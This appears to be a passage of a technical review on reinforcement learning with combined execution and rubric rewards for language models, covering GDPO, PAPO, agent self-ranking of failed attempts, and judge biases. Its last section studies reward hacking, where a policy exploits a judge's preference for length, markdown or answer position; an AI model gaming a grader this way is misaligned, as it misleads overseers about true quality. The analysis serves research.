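*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the information lost when a trainer adds several rewards together. With two rollouts and two yes/no rewards, each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. Totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, using a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$, so when one rollout earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both.

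*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to continuous scores. Adding the rewards makes any two combinations with the same total indistinguishable. In an equally weighted hybrid reward, a program that passes its tests but gets 0 from the judge gets the same total reward as one that fails them but gets 1.

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalizes first and adds afterwards. For an execution reward $e$ and a rubric reward $q$, with weights $w_e$ and $w_q$,

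$$S_i = w_e\,\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\sigma_e} + w_q\,\frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{S_i - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}.$$

The first formula uses each reward's mean and standard deviation within the group, so a reward that is the same for the whole group contributes zero. The second formula rescales the sums across the whole batch, so adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

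In the two-rollout example, totals of (0, 2) now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch rescaling, twice those for (0, 1). But GDPO recovers less information than the GDPO paper suggests. When all the totals in a group are equal, two equally weighted rewards normalize to exact opposites and add up to zero. This happens with three rollouts whose first rewards are (1, 1, 0) and second rewards are (0, 0, 1), although the paper says GDPO would give them non-zero advantages.

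The batch rescaling is useful for hybrid rewards because it divides every group's advantages by the same number, which preserves the rubric's weight. If that weight is a tenth of the execution weight, B's advantage in an all-fail group is 0.14 before the rescaling, compared with 1.73 for a lone pass in another group of four. Giving the rubric a narrow reward range doesn't have this effect under GRPO. However, the batch must contain some passes. If every group fails, the batch's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the rubric's weight, and B's advantage returns to 1.4.

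At equal weights, GDPO can also give the rubric more influence than a weighted sum does. When A is the only pass, the advantages before rescaling are 1.53 for A, 0.82 for B, −0.38 for C and −1.98 for D. The equally weighted sum gave B only 0.21. B's advantage is larger under GDPO because the rubric rewards vary less than the execution rewards, and GDPO scales both to the same spread.

### GDPO in training

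Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with ordinary GRPO applied to a simple sum of the rewards. They rewarded tool calls for correctness and format, and mathematics solutions for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. For code, they rewarded the share of tests passed and, only if every test passed, staying within a length limit. In some runs, they added a third reward for code that ran without errors.

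| Task and model | Measure | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Codeforces, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| Codeforces, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 69.5% | 69.4% |
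| | Programs with errors | 2.5% | 1.8% |

The tool-call results are the most reliable because they average five training runs. In mathematics, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 combinations of model and test, but were more accurate in only 10. The 7-billion-parameter model had scored 55.4% on AIME before training, so GDPO limited the accuracy lost to the length reward rather than improving accuracy. With three rewards for code, GDPO reduced errors and overlong answers but did little to raise the share of tests passed.

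Gating the length reward, so that only correct answers received it, helped more than separate normalization did. When Liu and colleagues added this gate, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with the ordinary sum. Changing the weights was much less effective. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit, apparently because being brief was so much easier than being correct. A rubric that is much easier to satisfy than the tests could cause the same problem.

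They also tried removing the division from ordinary GRPO. On tool calls, accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but the model never produced the correct format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division the format reward was too weak to teach the format. Amplifying a small reward, which is a danger in all-fail groups, can therefore be useful when the reward is accurate.

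Other researchers' results are mixed. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2% gain in average accuracy from switching from GRPO to GDPO. Ye and colleagues found that GDPO improved image captions when judges graded how correct, complete and well written they were. However, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes GDPO as an idea that failed. Normalizing every reward separately can also remove the priority given to correctness, as with B's advantage of 0.82.

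### PAPO

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, keep that priority by letting the rubric compare only correct answers. PAPO stands for Process-Aware Policy Optimization. It computes the advantage in three steps:

1. It normalizes the pass/fail reward over the whole group, as GRPO does:

$$A^{\text{out}}_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\max(\sigma_e, \epsilon)}.$$

2. It normalizes the rubric reward over the set $C$ of correct answers only:

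$$A^{\text{proc}}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i - \mu_{q,C}}{\max(\sigma_{q,C}, \epsilon)} & \text{if } e_i = 1 \text{ and } |C| \ge 2,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

3. It adds them:

$$A_i = A^{\text{out}}_i + A^{\text{proc}}_i.$$

The table shows the results of GDPO and PAPO on the same four rollouts. Each cell lists the advantages of A, B, C and D in that order. The GDPO values use equal weights and do not include batch rescaling.

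| Which rollouts pass | GDPO | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2, 1.4, 0.2, −1.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Only A | 1.53, 0.82, −0.38, −1.98 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| A and B | 0.8, 2.4, −0.8, −2.4 | 0, 2, −1, −1 |

Under PAPO, a failed rollout gets nothing from the judge, however good it looks. When rollouts A and B both pass but B's solution is better, A's lower rubric score cancels its credit for passing.

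Tan and colleagues trained on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem in each update. A rule-based checker compared each final answer with the known one. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, graded the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1 using a reference solution. Three people graded 332 correct answers from the starting model, and their majority verdict matched the judge's grade on 94.6% of them.

PAPO has stronger evidence behind it than most hybrid methods do. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3% with PAPO and 46.3% with the checker alone. Across five models and six tests, PAPO scored higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, and both losses were with the smallest Qwen model. The gain on OlympiadBench ranged from 3.3 to 6.1 points. The figures are averages over three seeds.

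PAPO's lead grew during training. With the checker alone, accuracy peaked at step 750 and then fell to 43.0%. Over the same run, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, as more groups became entirely correct. PAPO held that share at about 44%, because the judge could still rank correct answers against one another.

More non-zero advantages were not enough by themselves. Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's grades with other scores and kept the rest of the method unchanged:

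| Score used to compare correct answers | Best OlympiadBench result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's grades | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Random, three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| Random, five levels | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Length of the answer | 47.0% | 40.5% |

Random scores also give most all-correct groups a signal, but they made the model worse than training without a rubric. The gain must therefore come from what the grades measure. A finer five-level rubric with a larger judge raised PAPO's best result to 54.7%, though this test doesn't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the judge.

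### Why the product reward barely helped

A reward that multiplied the checker's result by the judge's grade reached 46.7% on OlympiadBench, only 0.4 points more than the checker alone. Tan and colleagues give two reasons for the small gain. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the large reward gap between the two dominates the standard deviation and hides differences in reasoning. In all-correct groups, they say, similar grades still produce advantages near zero.

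Only the first reason fits the formulas. In an all-correct group, every $e_i$ is 1, so the product reward is the judge's grade. GRPO then standardizes those grades as PAPO does, and the two methods produce the same advantages. Similar grades don't lead to small advantages, because dividing by their standard deviation scales up small differences. If the grades are identical, both methods produce zeros.

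PAPO's lead over the product reward must therefore come from mixed groups, at least initially. Take a group of eight with two wrong answers and six correct ones, five graded 1 and one graded 0.5:

| Answer | Product reward | PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, graded 1 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Correct, graded 0.5 | −0.44 | −1.66 |
| Wrong | −1.60 | −1.73 |

PAPO penalizes the weaker correct answer almost as much as a wrong one. This penalty could explain its better results, since the judge was usually right and the policy had many correct answers to choose from. It also means that supplying a signal in groups where every answer is correct cannot fully explain PAPO's success.

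Two other changes also suggest that the strength of the comparison among correct answers matters. Halving the weight of $A^{\text{proc}}$ lowered the score by about 3 points, although it barely changed how many answers had zero advantage. Normalizing the judge's grades over the whole group, with wrong answers set to 0, lowered the score from 51.3% to 49.6%. In that version, part of the rubric signal repeats the difference between right and wrong answers.

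### Where PAPO stops helping

PAPO's rubric term applies only when a group has at least two passes, so it adds nothing to groups with one pass or none. Groups with two or more passes are rare on hard tasks. In groups of eight, about 6% have two or more at a 5% success rate, and 0.3% do at a 1% success rate. In nearly all the others, PAPO is identical to GRPO with the execution reward alone. Tan and colleagues chose this restriction because training on the judge's grades alone had collapsed, and they wanted to stop wrong answers from earning credit.

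The PAPO experiments also excluded any problem that a reference model never solved in eight attempts, so even the hardest fifth of the training set had a measured success rate of 12.5%. They did not test PAPO on agents or with feedback from running code. Training on mathematics with PAPO improved scores on a small coding benchmark by 2.3 to 13.2 points, but this shows transfer to fairly easy programming problems and does not show that the method can learn from rare passes.

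PAPO's sum has another weakness, which appears only in larger groups. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and the judge gives one of them a lower grade than the other seven, which all get the same grade. For the low-graded answer,

$$A^{\text{out}} = 1, \qquad A^{\text{proc}} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65, \qquad A \approx -1.65.$$

Each wrong answer gets −1, so the update pushes the policy away from a correct answer more strongly than from the wrong ones. The size of the gap in grades doesn't matter, so a grade of 0.5 among seven grades of 1 has the same effect as a grade of 0 would.

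More generally, when $k$ of $G$ answers are correct and one gets a lower grade than the rest, it falls below the wrong answers if

$$\sqrt{k-1} > \frac{G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}.$$

In groups of eight or fewer, including those Tan and colleagues used, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. In groups of 16, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one when 6 to 14 of the answers are correct. Halving the rubric term would prevent this at that size, but it lowered accuracy in Tan and colleagues' groups of eight.

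For rare success, a more cautious combination would standardize the execution reward but only center the rubric reward:

$$A_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\sigma_e} + \lambda\,(q_i - \mu_q),$$

with the first term set to zero when every $e_i$ is equal. This keeps GRPO's strong response to a lone pass and limits the rubric's contribution to $\lambda$, even in a batch without any passes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, B gets 0.035 when all four rollouts fail, and A gets about 1.73 when it is the only pass. Neither the GDPO nor the PAPO experiments include this version, so it is unclear whether a rubric signal that weak would teach the policy enough to reach its first passes.

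## Giving credit to failed attempts in long agent tasks

A pass/fail reward wastes the most work when the policy is a software agent. The agent reads a bug report, searches a repository, edits files and runs commands before a test suite scores the whole attempt 1 or 0. Peng and colleagues collected 107,185 such attempts, averaging 47.5 turns and about 21,000 tokens each. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) needed up to 512 isolated computing environments for a single training step, and their agent spent an average of about 19 minutes on each attempt at a test problem.

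Much of that work can be good even when the tests fail. One of their examples is an issue with a class called `MultiIndex`. In the first attempt, the agent found the class, added a check there and wrote a script that raised the expected error, but the fix was incomplete. In the second, the agent edited a more general class, caused a circular import and got stuck trying to repair it. Both attempts get an execution reward of 0, but an engineer taking over would much rather start from the first.

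### Ranking failures in pairs

Wu and colleagues have the policy judge its own attempts, a method they call Behavioral Self-Rewarding. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts, and the tests sort them into passes and failures.
2. The trainer condenses each attempt. It removes the policy's reasoning, keeps every command, shortens long outputs and adds a few statistics, such as the number of repeated commands.
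3. The policy compares pairs of attempts that had the same test result. It must name a winner and call its preference slight, clear or strong. For this step only, it also sees the reference patch, a known correct fix.
4. The trainer turns these verdicts into a score $s_i$ for each attempt. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which attempt $i$ beats attempt $j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$, and gives stronger preferences more weight.
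5. It standardizes the scores and sets those near the average to zero.
6. It centers the remaining values, rescales them so that the largest is 1 or −1, and multiplies them by a cap.

The policy compares failed attempts by how close each got to the real bug, how useful its evidence was, how sensible its edits were, and how easy its failure would be to recover from. If there are four or fewer failures, the policy compares every pair. Eight failures would make 28 pairs, so the trainer instead runs a tournament of 20 comparisons that tends to match attempts with similar records.

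In step 5, the standardized score $z_i$ becomes

$$u_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(|z_i|-\delta,\,0)}{\tau}\right),$$

with $\delta = \tau = 0.5$. Scores within half a standard deviation of the average become zero, and the curve flattens out for extreme scores. If $q_i$ is the value after centering and rescaling, the final reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} a_0\,q_i & \text{if the attempt fails,}\\ 1 + a_1\,q_i & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

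As long as $a_0 + a_1 < 1$, every pass has a higher reward than every failure. The main experiments set $a_0$ to 0.15 and $a_1$ to 0, so failures get rewards between −0.15 and 0.15 and every pass gets 1.

Here is an illustrative group of four attempts that all failed:

| Attempt | Fitted score | Standardized score | Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
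| B | 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1.3 | −1.26 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −1.41 |

Wu and colleagues trained with leave-one-out advantages. GRPO would have cancelled the cap, as the last two columns show. With leave-one-out, the best failure in an all-fail group of eight has an advantage of at most 0.17, compared with 1 for a lone pass. If one of the eight attempts passes, the best failure's advantage can reach only about 0.03.

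The step meant to suppress small differences doesn't reliably suppress them, because it works on standardized scores. It removes the middle of the ranking whether the attempts differ a lot or hardly at all. With a threshold of 0.5, at least one attempt always falls outside the suppressed range unless all the scores are equal. When there are only two failures, one gets 0.15 and the other −0.15, even if their scores barely differ.

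The formula also fails when one attempt is clearly the best and the other seven have nearly equal scores. Only the best attempt then falls outside the suppressed range, so centering subtracts its own value from it and its bonus is zero. Forced choices between the other seven should usually spread their scores enough to prevent this.

### What the ranking added

The training tasks were 4,578 bug fixes from a collection called R2E-Gym. Wu and colleagues tested the models on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of 300 other real issues. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed:

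| Model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with ranking | Live, tests only | Live, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The ranking helped in every row, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. It also helped on a set of command-line tasks, but only by two to four extra successes in 267 attempts.

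The published standard deviations on SWE-bench Verified, 0.5 to 1.7 points, come from testing each finished model three times. They don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated, and Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs. (Each run took six to eight days, on 64 GPUs for the smaller model and 128 for the larger.) The larger model's gain of 1.1 points is smaller than its baseline's standard deviation. The two rows for the smaller model may also be checkpoints from the same runs, in which case they are not independent evidence.

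A control experiment suggests that the content of the ranking contributes to the gain. When the researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter model random bonuses in the same range, it scored 30.9% after 270 steps, about the same as the 31.0% from tests alone. Random grades did more damage in Tan and colleagues' experiments with PAPO, as one would expect, since PAPO normalizes grades to full strength and this method keeps them small.

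The policy was only a moderately accurate judge. Every ten training steps, a larger model, Kimi K2.5, repeated 200 of the policy's comparisons. Agreement between the two models, measured by macro F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, with a slight decline later in training. If the measure covers only which attempt won, guessing would score about 0.5. Apparently, a weak but informative ranking can help when its influence is tightly capped.

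Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain either. The comparisons made training take about 20% longer, but 270 steps with the ranking gave a better result than 400 steps without it.

The agent's habits changed only a little. It opened a relevant file before its first edit in 74.8% of attempts, up from 73.3%, and tested its changes slightly more often. The judge's instructions favour both behaviours.

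Wu and colleagues also tried ordinary rubric scoring, with less encouraging results. In one version, a judge checked each attempt separately against fixed criteria and subtracted points for unmet criteria and bad behaviour. In another, the judge scored the whole group of attempts together from 1 to 5. Neither clearly helped in preliminary runs, and the researchers didn't tune them further. These experiments are therefore weak evidence against standard rubric scores, but the best evidence for grading an agent's failures comes from pairwise comparisons guided by a rubric.

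### Grading how the agent checked its work

Orchard's rubric gives credit for different things. Peng and colleagues wanted to reward agents for testing their own fixes, something that a pass/fail result ignores. Their judge reads the whole attempt and the final patch, then grades seven dimensions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1:

| What the judge grades | Weight |
|---|---|
| The fix is focused and addresses the root cause | 0.15 |
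| The agent's own tests reproduce the reported problem | 0.18 |
| Those tests cover edge cases | 0.12 |
| They make precise checks instead of just printing a success message | 0.15 |
| They would catch a wrong or incomplete fix | 0.14 |
| The agent ran existing tests to look for new breakage | 0.12 |
| The agent acted on failures instead of ignoring them | 0.14 |

The last six rows cover self-verification and make up 0.85 of the total. The judge grades them as independently as possible of whether the patch passed. It can see the official tests and the reference patch, but may use them only to decide whether the agent's own tests were relevant, broad and strict enough. It must not compare the agent's edit with the reference line by line. It also should not deduct points just because an error message appears, since errors are normal while an agent explores, but it does deduct points if the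 agent ignores or misreports the error.

Because of this independence, rubric scores can differ sharply from test results. Suppose one agent guesses a good fix and submits it without checking anything. It gets full marks for the fix and none for verification, so its rubric score is 0.15. Another agent reproduces the bug, writes precise tests and runs the existing suite, but misses an edge case and fails. With half marks for the fix, for coverage and for catching wrong patches, and full marks for the rest, its rubric score is about 0.80. In a weighted sum of rubric score and test result, the failed attempt would score higher than the successful one once the rubric's weight exceeded about 61%.

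So the rule for combining the two rewards matters a lot here, but the method description doesn't give one. The results don't isolate the rubric's effect either. Training with the rubric reward reached 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 69.1% with Balanced Adaptive Rollout, a difference of about three problems. It is unclear whether the rubric run used the same balanced sampling, and none of the software ablations removes only the rubric, so the rubric may have helped slightly or not at all.

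When success is rare, it is also unclear which near misses deserve credit. Orchard's rubric gives very little credit to an agent that finds the right function but writes no tests, although that agent may have done the hardest part. Self-verification should be most useful to an agent that can already produce plausible fixes and needs to notice which ones are wrong.

### Rubrics for individual issues

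*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to finding the right place in the code. A model writes a separate rubric for each issue. The rubric can name the files and functions likely to matter and the kind of change required. It can also include criteria for avoiding repeated ineffective checks and staying within a reasonable number of steps.

A second model scores the finished attempt against the rubric. Han and colleagues trained this scorer on two kinds of pairs of attempts. In the first kind, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In the second, both attempts were plausible, and a larger model used the rubric to choose between them. The second kind could teach the scorer to rank failed attempts, which pass/fail labels alone cannot do.

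If $s$ is the rubric score, between 0 and 1, a failed attempt gets $(1-\gamma)s$ and a passing one gets $\gamma + (1-\gamma)s$, where $\gamma$ is between 0.5 and 1. Han and colleagues present this as a reward with a guaranteed margin between passes and failures. It is the same as an ordinary weighted sum,

$$R = \gamma\,e + (1-\gamma)\,s,$$

with a rubric weight below 50%. They train with GRPO, so the margin controls the order of passes and failures, but not how strongly the policy learns from failures alone.

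They compared this reward with an execution-only one, starting both runs from the same checkpoint. These are the shares of SWE-bench Verified that each model solved:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

Adding the rubric to execution feedback raised the smaller model's score by 2.7 points and the larger model's by 2.4. But execution-only training made the smaller model worse, so its full recipe gained only 1.1 points over no reinforcement learning. The tests may have given the smaller model too little to learn from, or the execution-only run may have been poorly tuned. The training curves include a band for run-to-run variation, but the final scores have no reported spread or number of runs.

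Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue, which is unsurprising because the rubric can include efficiency as a criterion. The experiment grades both passing and failing attempts, so it can't show whether grading the passes or grading the failures produced the gain.

### A learned score without a rubric

A judge may not need a written rubric. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model to read an attempt and predict whether it resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Reinforcement learning with this score improved the result on SWE-bench Verified by 3 points compared with execution feedback. That is about the same as the gain from issue-specific rubrics, although the policies and training data differ too much for a direct comparison.

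An earlier experiment with two smaller-scale versions is more useful for anyone choosing a judge. Shum and colleagues first used each version to choose the best of several attempts, which improved the result by 4.7 points with one and 4.5 with the other. When they then used each version as a reward, training was steady with the first but collapsed with the second.

Choosing the best attempt tests only the top of the ranking, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. The version that failed had an AUC (the chance of scoring a random pass above a random failure) 0.095 lower than the other version's, and its scores were much less reliable as probabilities. With only two versions to compare, there is no way to tell which weakness caused the collapse.

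To test whether a judge can tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt, one could take pairs of failed attempts, let an agent continue from each, and check whether the attempt with the higher score succeeded more often. For all-fail groups, this would be more relevant than the AUC test that Tao and colleagues ran on HERO's reward model, because even a good AUC doesn't directly show that the judge can make this distinction.

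### Good steps in a bad attempt

All of these rewards still give one number to the whole attempt. In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, the baseline agent typically took about 29 steps and made its first edit around the fifth. It might find the right file in those first steps, then use the rest on a mistaken repair. If the judge ranks this as the best of the failed attempts, the update reinforces both the search and the mistaken repair.

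Peng and colleagues have a method for separating the two, which they use in supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. A teacher model reads a failed attempt together with its test results. It estimates the probability of eventual success, $V(s_t)$, at selected steps, and the trainer interpolates the rest. The credit for a step is the change in that estimate:

$$c_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

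The trainer then keeps only the stretches in which every step raises the estimate by at least 0.05. The policy learns to imitate only those steps, with the earlier history as context. A typical stretch is about two steps long and covers something like finding a file or working out part of the cause.

These differences have the same form as a potential-based bonus without discounting. Keeping only the increases stops the differences from cancelling over the attempt, but the theorem's guarantee then no longer applies.

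A model trained on about 32,000 successful attempts scored 59.3% on SWE-bench Verified, and adding the useful parts of about 32,000 failed attempts raised the score to 61.2%. This is encouraging, but the addition also roughly doubled the number of training attempts, so some of the 1.9-point gain may come from having more data of any kind. Peng and colleagues had more than 74,000 successes available, so they could have tested this by adding another 32,000 successes instead of the failures.

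They also report that the estimated probability rose and then fell in 98.9% of the failed attempts, and take this as a sign that the estimates follow real progress. But the prompt instructs the teacher to start between 0.3 and 0.5, raise the probability during correct exploration, lower it at the critical mistake and finish below 0.2, which practically guarantees that shape. The improvement in the trained model is therefore much better evidence for the method than the shape of the curves.

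### Whether to grade failures, passes or both

Wu and colleagues tested this choice directly with the 14-billion-parameter model:

| Attempts that the policy compared | Average success rate | Problems solved at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| Both | 33.1% | 44.6% |

Grading only failed attempts worked better than grading only passing ones, and grading both brought no further benefit. In Tao and colleagues' ablation of HERO, grading failures also worked better than grading passes, but grading both worked best. Neither result is strong by itself. The 1.2-point gap in the table is about 18 successes in 1,500 attempts, from one reported training run per version.

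PAPO seems to point in the opposite direction, since it improved accuracy by grading only correct answers. But the three methods worked under different conditions:

| | HERO | Behavioral Self-Rewarding | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Mathematics | Bugs in software repositories | Mathematics |
| How often the policy succeeds | 48% on easily checked tests before reinforcement learning | 31–34% on SWE-bench Verified with tests alone | 46% on OlympiadBench with the checker alone |
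| Judge | Separate mathematics reward model | The policy itself, with a reference patch | GPT-OSS-20B, with a reference solution |
| Most that a failure can earn | 0.05 to 0.1 in the main runs | 0.15 | Nothing |

The success rates come from different tests, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty. But PAPO's training set excluded the hardest problems, so a method that compares correct answers had many to compare, while a method that compares failures would have had fewer and fewer as the policy improved.

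The number of attempts available for comparison changes quickly with the success rate. For groups of eight:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least two failures | Groups with at least two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 30% | 99.9% | 74% |
| 60% | 89% | 99% |
| 90% | 19% | over 99.9% |

When 5% of attempts pass, a judge that grades only passes scores few attempts. The same is true of a judge that grades only failures when 90% pass. The best choice can therefore change during a training run, and can differ between easy and hard tasks in the same batch.

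The risk of reward hacking doesn't rule out grading failed attempts. Tan and colleagues excluded failures from grading after training on the judge's grades alone had collapsed, but in that experiment a wrong answer with a good grade could beat a correct one. HERO and Behavioral Self-Rewarding both keep every pass above every failure, and PAPO's experiments never tested limited credit of that kind. PAPO does show that a judge can be very useful for grading passes when its grades agree with people's. The experiments with HERO and Behavioral Self-Rewarding didn't compare the judge's grades for failures with people's, and people may reasonably disagree about which failed attempt came closest.

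For tasks that the policy rarely completes, the evidence favours grading failures. The credit for a failure should stay small compared with the advantage of a pass, so the training method needs to be one that doesn't rescale that credit within each group. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a signal this weak can be enough. Once a task regularly produces two or more passes, it is reasonable to grade the passes too, especially if solution quality matters beyond passing the tests.

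When Wu and colleagues graded only failures, they included failures from all-fail groups and from groups with some passes. The gain could come mostly from the second kind, which would make it little evidence of a benefit on tasks with almost no successes. An experiment that gives bonuses only in all-fail groups is still needed to settle this. Wu and colleagues' run is also worth repeating without the reference patch, since the policy may judge progress much less accurately when it can't see the solution.

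## Biases and errors of the judge

When every attempt in a group fails its tests, the judge's grades alone determine which attempts the policy learns from. Random grading errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates, but if the judge consistently overrates some feature of the text, each update pushes the policy toward that feature.

### Random error and bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for an attempt $y$ as a sum of three parts:

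$$J(y) = Q(y) + B(y) + \epsilon.$$

$Q$ is the attempt's true quality. $B$ is the bias, which depends on features of the text such as its length or tone, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[Q(y)] + \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[B(y)].$$

Random noise in the judge's scores averages out as long as its mean is zero for every attempt, whatever the attempt contains. Bias in the scores remains, and training increases it in the same way that it increases quality.

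Noise still makes training less efficient. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which noise increases, so the part of the update that reflects true quality gets weaker. If the noise has the same variance as true quality and there is no bias, the correlation between reward and quality falls to $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71.

A judge's bias changes the GRPO update only if it favours some attempts in a group over others. If the judge gives every attempt an extra half point, the update stays the same, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

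Repeating the same prompt does little to remove a judge's bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open-weight models score single texts and found that the scores depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options. Averaging over ten different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings. Averaging ten scores from the same order achieved only 8% of that gain, while averaging three from different orders achieved 70%.

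A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their verdicts but were the most strongly influenced by which answer came first.

### Length and formatting

The evidence on length bias looks contradictory. Norman and colleagues found a near-zero correlation (at most 0.0103) between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers for all 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same models and found large length preferences in some of them.

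Soumik's test is the better one for bias because it holds the content fixed. In one set of pairs, the second answer was a padded version of the first, about 2.8 times as long. In another, the two answers had the same content, one in markdown (with headings, bullets and bold type) and the other in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The table shows how often each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer minus how often it preferred the other:

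| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The correlation that Norman and colleagues report does not separate length from quality. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation, so a value near zero is hard to interpret. Soumik's length results come from only 50 pairs, but a gap of 0.40 is too large to be due to chance.

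The preference for markdown was stronger than the preference for length in every judge except Llama, where the two were about equal. Four of the five judges also favored markdown more than people did. On 30 of the pairs, these judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

These results all come from pairwise comparisons. The effects may be smaller when a judge grades a single attempt, because it has no plainer or shorter version to compare it with. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared model and human scores for single essays. On one collection, human scores correlated with length at 0.71, and the model relied on length less than people did. On another, it relied on length moderately more. Length bias in rubric grading therefore seems to vary with the judge and the task. This bias matters for training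 because attempts by the same policy differ in length and formatting, and the judge can reward some of them for those differences.

### Order of presentation

Position bias usually means a preference for the first or second of two answers, and in this sense it can affect only pairwise comparisons. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half after swapping the order of every pair. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04, but used pairs of identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. Wu and colleagues rank failed attempts using pairwise comparisons, so this bias can affect their ranking unless the trainer balances the order of the answers.

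A judge that grades one attempt at a time can be biased by the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores. Xu and colleagues rotated the five score descriptions in the prompt so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time. Yes/no grading did not avoid the problem, since most of the judges were less biased with three or five options than with two or nine.

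When a judge graded several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different position also changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, and found that judges changed their verdicts more often than variation between repeated gradings would explain.

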